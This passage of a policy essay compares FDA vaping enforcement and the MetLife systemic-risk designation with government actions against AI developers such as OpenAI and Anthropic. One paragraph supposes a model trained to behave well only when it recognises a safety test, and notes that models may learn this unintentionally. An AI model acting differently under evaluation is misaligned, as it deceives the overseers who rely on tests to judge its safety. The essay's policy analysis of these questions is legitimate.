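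Puff Bar, the largest disposable brand, then found another way to avoid the FDA's rules. In July 2020 the agency told the brand's seller to take its products off the market. The brand returned early the next year with synthetic nicotine, which its sellers claimed was not a tobacco product and so was outside the FDA's authority. Congress extended that authority to synthetic nicotine in the spring of 2022.

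In June 2022 the FDA refused permission for all of Juul's remaining products. It said the company's data were incomplete and partly contradictory on whether harmful chemicals could leak from the cartridges, though it knew of no immediate hazard. A court suspended the refusal the next day. The FDA put it on hold in July, withdrew it in June 2024 and authorised Juul's device with tobacco and menthol cartridges in July 2025. Juul therefore never had to stop selling these products. But it spent almost five years under review, two of them with the refusal unresolved, while unauthorised disposables were widely sold, many by makers that had never applied for authorisation.

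Juul was like a drug company that pays for an approval while its rivals sell unapproved tablets. Its complaint about disposable e-cigarettes was justified but irrelevant to the FDA's refusal. If chemicals might leak from a cartridge, the FDA had a reason to ask for better data, whatever other companies were selling.

By 2024 only 7.8 per cent of high-school students vaped, far below the peak. By that measure young people are safer than they were in 2019, although it is hard to say how much the FDA's choice of targets contributed. More than half of the school students who vaped used disposables.

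### MetLife

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the council place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, even if the company has broken no rule.

The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. AIG was an obvious choice because it had needed a bailout of about $180 billion, but MetLife had not needed one. The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration. After twelve meetings and more than 21,000 pages of submissions, it voted nine to one on 18 December 2014 to designate the company. MetLife's competitors that were not designated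 sold similar policies without the extra supervision.

Only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and it won in March 2016. In U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had quietly departed from its own published guidance in two ways:

- It had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble. In MetLife's case it simply assumed trouble and asked what would follow.
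- It had said that a threat to stability meant damage severe enough to hurt the broader economy. For MetLife it added up what other firms had at stake, including $30.6 billion in one type of security, but never estimated what they would lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which would have protected some of them.

Collyer also objected that the council had deliberately ignored the cost to MetLife. The company said supervision would cost it billions of dollars. A cost that large could make an insurer more likely to fail, which was the risk the council wanted to reduce. The council probably could not have calculated the cost precisely, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers.

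MetLife won because the council had not followed its own rules or shown how the harm would happen. Unequal treatment played no part in the ruling, and Collyer left the company's remaining arguments undecided. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, she could only dismiss the case or cancel the designation, so she could not send the decision back for better reasons while keeping the supervision in place.

The remaining designations ended within three years. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold more than $200 billion in lending assets. It released AIG in 2017. One member, who had been on the council when it designated AIG, objected because nothing in the new analysis had changed his mind. He said AIG had shrunk because its business collapsed, while GE Capital had reduced its risks on purpose.

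That left only Prudential, which complained of an "unbalanced playing field" and asked the council to free it as well, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). This is the clearest example of firm A's argument, and Prudential used it to seek less regulation for itself rather than more for its competitors. A court had freed MetLife because of the council's mistakes, without finding that MetLife was safe, so the ruling was little evidence about the risk from Prudential. The council voted unanimously to release Prudential in October 2018, as National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* reported. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform objected that this freed the last of the four firms from the Federal Reserve's oversight.

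The council has not designated another company of this kind since. It could have answered Prudential's complaint by examining other large insurers, but its process had lost political support by then. The House Financial Services Committee (2017) had called the process "arbitrary and inconsistent" after reading internal documents. The economics blog Money and Banking argued that officials had also made the power to designate a weaker deterrent by making future designations so unlikely.

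*Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, 2026) found that the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designations committee did not meet during the audit period, December 2019 to July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees were still monitoring risks, and the auditors found no failure to carry out the law. They suggested changing the charter.

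In March 2026 the council proposed to look first at risky activities across the market "rather than single out individual firms", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it in the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. It would designate a company only if that approach failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. The proposal would be fairer to competitors, and it follows Collyer's ruling on costs. It would also make any new designation hard, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. But a rule about an activity protects the public only if a regulator writes it, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that one will.

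Nobody can say with much confidence whether the designations made the public safer. None of the four companies has needed a bailout of its own since, but no crisis like that of 2008 has tested them. The clearest benefit is that designation gave the companies a reason to become less dangerous. GE Capital earned its release by doing so. In January 2016, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American life insurance business, citing the burden of regulation among its reasons. It completed the separation the following year, even though it had won in court by then.

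### Which AI cases they resemble

Officials had a reason to start with each of these companies, so the outcomes depended more on how they treated the companies' competitors. The EPA changed its tests for all carmakers within a week and later brought cases against other companies that had been doing much the same as Volkswagen. The FDA based its enforcement priority on device design and then had to pursue disposable e-cigarettes for years. The financial council ended the unequal treatment of insurers by supervising none of them, which benefits the public least of the three outcomes.

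The inquiries into OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion most resemble the Volkswagen case. Outside events drew attention to one company, and its competitors then disclosed incidents of their own. While the OpenAI inquiries are still open, state officials could copy the EPA's letter by telling every frontier developer that they will check how it monitors models during testing. If they later found a similar failure at Google or Anthropic, OpenAI would have been the first developer pursued but not the only one.

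OpenAI's case differs from Volkswagen's because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion itself. Volkswagen received a criminal penalty because it lied to regulators for more than a year. A closer match would be a developer that trained a model to behave well only when it recognised a safety test, then denied doing so. Even then, investigators would find it harder to prove what had happened, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software. Researchers could also drive a Volkswagen with measuring equipment in the boot, but outsiders cannot examine a model that a company has not released.

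The June 2026 export order against Anthropic has more in common with the campaign against flavoured cartridges. Both were meant to stop customers from misusing a product, and in both cases the customers could turn to something similar. The FDA published its criterion and evidence before it acted, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published neither. But the FDA's experience shows that even a neutral, public and well-reasoned criterion can send people to an equally harmful product if it is based on the product's form instead of its danger. An AI rule based on computing operations has the same weakness. Closed AI models are easier to police than disposable e-cigarettes, however, because only a few large companies make them.

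MetLife's case is a good comparison for orders that name a single company because of what might happen, such as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic or a suspension under section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act. Collyer's questions would be good ones to ask officials in those cases: how the model would cause the harm, how likely that is, whether the agency has followed its own published test, and what the order will cost. Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation failed on the first question. However, most export-control decisions are exempt from this kind of review.

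Another part of the council's proposed guidance would suit AI. Before designating a company, the council would tell it how to remove the threat and give it time to do so. A developer could use that time to repair a safeguard, and the public would get the repair without a long court case. The delay would have to be much shorter than in finance. The council studied MetLife for seventeen months before it voted, and by then a frontier model may be obsolete or may already have done the damage that officials feared.

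A law on AI orders should also spare judges the choice Collyer faced between dismissing the case and cancelling the designation. If officials had good evidence that a model was dangerous but explained themselves badly, a judge could give them two weeks to supply proper reasons and leave the safeguards in place until then. The judge could also ask what they had done about the developer's competitors. Prudential was the last company on the council's list for about a year, and the council never had to explain in court why it had not added another.
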